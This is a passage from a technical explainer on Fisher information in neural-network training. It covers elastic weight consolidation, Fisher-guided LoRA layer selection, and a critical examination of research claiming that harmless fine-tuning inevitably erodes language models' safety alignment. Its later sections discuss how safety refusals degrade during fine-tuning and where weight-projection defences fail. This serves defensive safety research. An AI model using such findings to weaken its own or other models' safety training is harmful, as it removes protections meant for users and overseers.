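L_B(θ) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_{A,i})²,

where L_B is the loss on task B and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights with larger Fᵢ.

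In the first experiment, a network learned several versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, it forgot the earlier versions. With an equal penalty on changing every weight, it remembered more but could not learn the new version well. With EWC, it remembered the earlier versions and learned the new one. In a second experiment, one network learned ten Atari games in sequence, with a total score of 10 meaning human level on all of them. Ordinary training never scored above 1. EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks, one for each game.

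Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher estimate by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise confined to weights with no estimated Fisher information should have had no effect, but it damaged the score as much as noise scaled to the inverse of the Fisher values. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of F cannot explain this if the diagonal entries really were zero, because F has no negative eigenvalues, so a zero on its diagonal makes the whole row zero. In that case, the damage came from terms beyond the quadratic approximation or from game situations missing from the sample used to compute F. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

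Liu and Chang found a problem with small Fisher values, and the spring picture also shows its size. If task B pulls on a weight with a constant force u, the penalty stops the weight at a distance u/(cFᵢ), so halving Fᵢ doubles the distance. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, had already pointed out that the values are close to zero at the end of a task because training has just minimised the loss.

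Old curvature also goes stale, because the penalty keeps using F at θ_A however far the weights move. Chaudhry and colleagues partly address both problems by keeping a running average of the Fisher values during training:

F_new = αF_batch + (1 − α)F_old.

The average includes values from before the loss reached its minimum, and the method uses one stored set for all tasks. It also adds a score for each weight, based on how much the loss changed relative to the estimated KL divergence as that weight moved during training. Both quantities describe the path the model has already taken. The model may follow a different path on the next task, and neither quantity gives the Fisher matrix along that path, which the path bound on TV requires.

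Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the basic result on digit images with shuffled pixels and on rotated digits. EWC greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. Results on larger models are less consistent. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) applies a Fisher-weighted penalty to guard models, which screen text for harmful content, while fine-tuning them on harmless instructions. The penalty cut the drift in safety-related activations by 37% in one model, 17% in another and less than 1% in a third.

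### Choosing layers and weights by Fisher information

Some 2026 methods use F to choose which parts of a model to train. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) work with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small low-rank matrix added to each chosen weight matrix. They measure each layer's average empirical Fisher value on the new task. Because this requires backward passes, they use a substitute that takes less compute, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. Across four language models and two tasks, layers with lower similarity tended to have higher Fisher values, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. Their method trains only the layers whose similarity is below a threshold.

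They fine-tuned Llama models on maths problems and then tested maths and commonsense reasoning. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, maths | Llama-3.2-1B, commonsense | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.6 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| LoRA in all layers | 51.8 | 25.8 | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| LoRA with an equal penalty on all weights | 46.2 | 29.8 | 65.2 | 52.5 |
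| LoRA with EWC | 51.9 | 27.5 | 65.2 | 50.9 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 52.2 | 31.8 | 66.9 | 58.1 |

Selecting layers preserved far more commonsense reasoning than EWC did. On the larger model, even the penalty that doesn't use F did slightly better than EWC at the same maths accuracy. The Fisher values used for selection are computed on the new task, so they show where training is effective, not which weights the old abilities depend on. The improvement in retention was found by experiment, and the quadratic estimate does not predict it.

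Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, explain why so few weights change much in reinforcement learning. The expected gradient for weight i is the covariance between the reward and that weight's score, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|gᵢ| ≤ sd(reward) · √Fᵢ,

where the standard deviation is over the model's own responses to each prompt. This is the earlier bound on the expected value of any quantity, applied to a change in one weight. For a reward of 0 or 1, a weight with a tiny Fisher value therefore has a tiny expected gradient, whichever responses earn the reward.

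In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on maths with reinforcement learning. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by initial Fisher value achieved 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse. Freezing the other weights does not by itself limit the KL divergence, because the weights still being trained are those whose changes affect predictions most.

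Fisher values computed before training can become outdated here too. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore tracks the distribution of Fisher information across the weights during fine-tuning. The paper motivates this by assuming that the overall size of F stays roughly constant while its distribution shifts.

### Does fine-tuning stay outside the high-Fisher directions?

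Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a language model more willing to comply with harmful requests. This is surprising if safe behaviour depends on only a few directions in weight space, because an update for an unrelated task should barely move the weights along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can start outside these directions and still curve into them.

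They measure safety by the average log probability the model gives to ideal responses, and assume that the original model matches the distribution of ideal responses exactly. An appendix replaces this with a weaker local assumption. Under the exact assumption, the loss of safety is the KL divergence from the original to the fine-tuned model on safety prompts, so the quadratic estimate applies, with F averaged over those prompts. For an update in a random direction, the expected loss is very small, as with the random directions considered earlier.

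Their argument needs three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few large eigenvalues account for nearly all of F.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component along the corresponding eigenvectors, the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** The vector Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, does have a component along them. Its size, after multiplying by the square root of F, is at least κ.

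Now idealise training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously downhill. After time t,

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

Only the second term has a component in the sensitive directions, so the weights drift into them in proportion to t². Putting this drift into the quadratic estimate gives a divergence of about κ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues conclude that safety degrades at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, and call the degradation structurally inevitable under these conditions.

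In a model with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, let the safety behaviour be a number with mean 10θ₂ and unit-variance noise, so F is diagonal with entries 0 and 100. Fine-tuning starts at (0, 0) with the loss θ₁θ₂ − θ₁. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so the weights initially move only along θ₁, which has no effect on safety. But as θ₁ grows, the loss pushes θ₂ down. Under gradient flow, θ₁ = sinh t and θ₂ = 1 − cosh t, so the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.020 at t = 0.2, about sixteen times as much.

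The drift into the sensitive directions follows from the conditions, but the t⁴ loss does not. The quadratic estimate has a remainder of order ‖δ‖³, which is of order t³ here because the weights move a distance proportional to t. For small t, a possible error of order t³ outweighs a term of order t⁴, so the lower bound says nothing. In the example, changing the mean to 10(θ₂ + ½θ₁²) leaves F at the start, the gradient and the coupling exactly as they were, but the two parameters' effects on the mean now almost cancel:

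| Mean of the safety behaviour | KL at t = 0.2, ordinary training | KL at t = 0.2, θ₂ held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10θ₂ | 0.020 nats | 0 |
| 10(θ₂ + ½θ₁²) | 0.000002 nats | 0.020 nats |

Holding θ₂ fixed corresponds to a common defence that removes the sensitive component from every update. This defence works perfectly for the first mean but causes all the damage for the second. Such near-exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real network, but we cannot tell from F at the starting weights whether drift into its top directions does harm. In another appendix, Springer and colleagues let F change under a Lipschitz condition. Their t⁴ result there also requires κ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the sensitive directions rotate. This requirement rules out the second mean, but the main theorem omits it.

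Their experiments test the first condition and the usefulness of the quadratic form. They computed F for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers, and found a few dominant eigenvalues. If each response supplied one gradient, F could have had at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues anyway. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. For each run, they computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the actual weight change Δ, and had another language model rate the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

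When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the harmful datasets from the benign ones. However, it failed to flag 100 ordinary-looking instruction examples that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety, and training on these raised LLaMA's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes the model's top directions, which makes F at the original weights less relevant. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's rating was 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school maths, compared with 1.11 before.

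None of these experiments measured the initial orthogonality, the coupling κ or the growth with time, so the proposed mechanism remains untested in language models. Springer and colleagues say the necessary curvature calculation takes too much computation. But κ depends on H only through the product Hg. Granziol and Juarev's finite-difference method computes Hg with just two extra gradients, and it has run on far larger models than these. One product with F would then give an upper limit on κ, which would be close to κ if the first condition holds.

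Later measurements support the idea that F changes during fine-tuning but cast some doubt on the idea that safety is a sharply curved region. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training made F on safety prompts much smaller and flatter, although a few directions still dominated it. Harmless fine-tuning then raised F again in the feed-forward layers near the output. Refusals dropped sharply, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. A model that refuses harmful requests with near certainty would have a small F, like model A at a confident starting point, so the KL estimate can be far too low. Computing the actual KL divergence on refusal prompts during fine-tuning, as TRPO's line search does for its own states, would reveal the underestimate.

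*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B at every step while fine-tuning it on 5,000 harmless instructions. The weights drifted steadily along directions associated with dangerous behaviour as the model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. This shows that the loss of safety built up over many steps, but it doesn't show that the drift began at zero.

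A fixed set of protected directions may not be able to separate safety from ability. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for testing safety repairs, cites a finding that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, argue that keeping weight updates orthogonal loses much of its effect as the signal passes through non-linear layers. They instead limit how far fine-tuning shifts the activations towards competing tokens. In tests on three model families and 14 tasks, this preserved general abilities better than the alternatives they tried and took about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.
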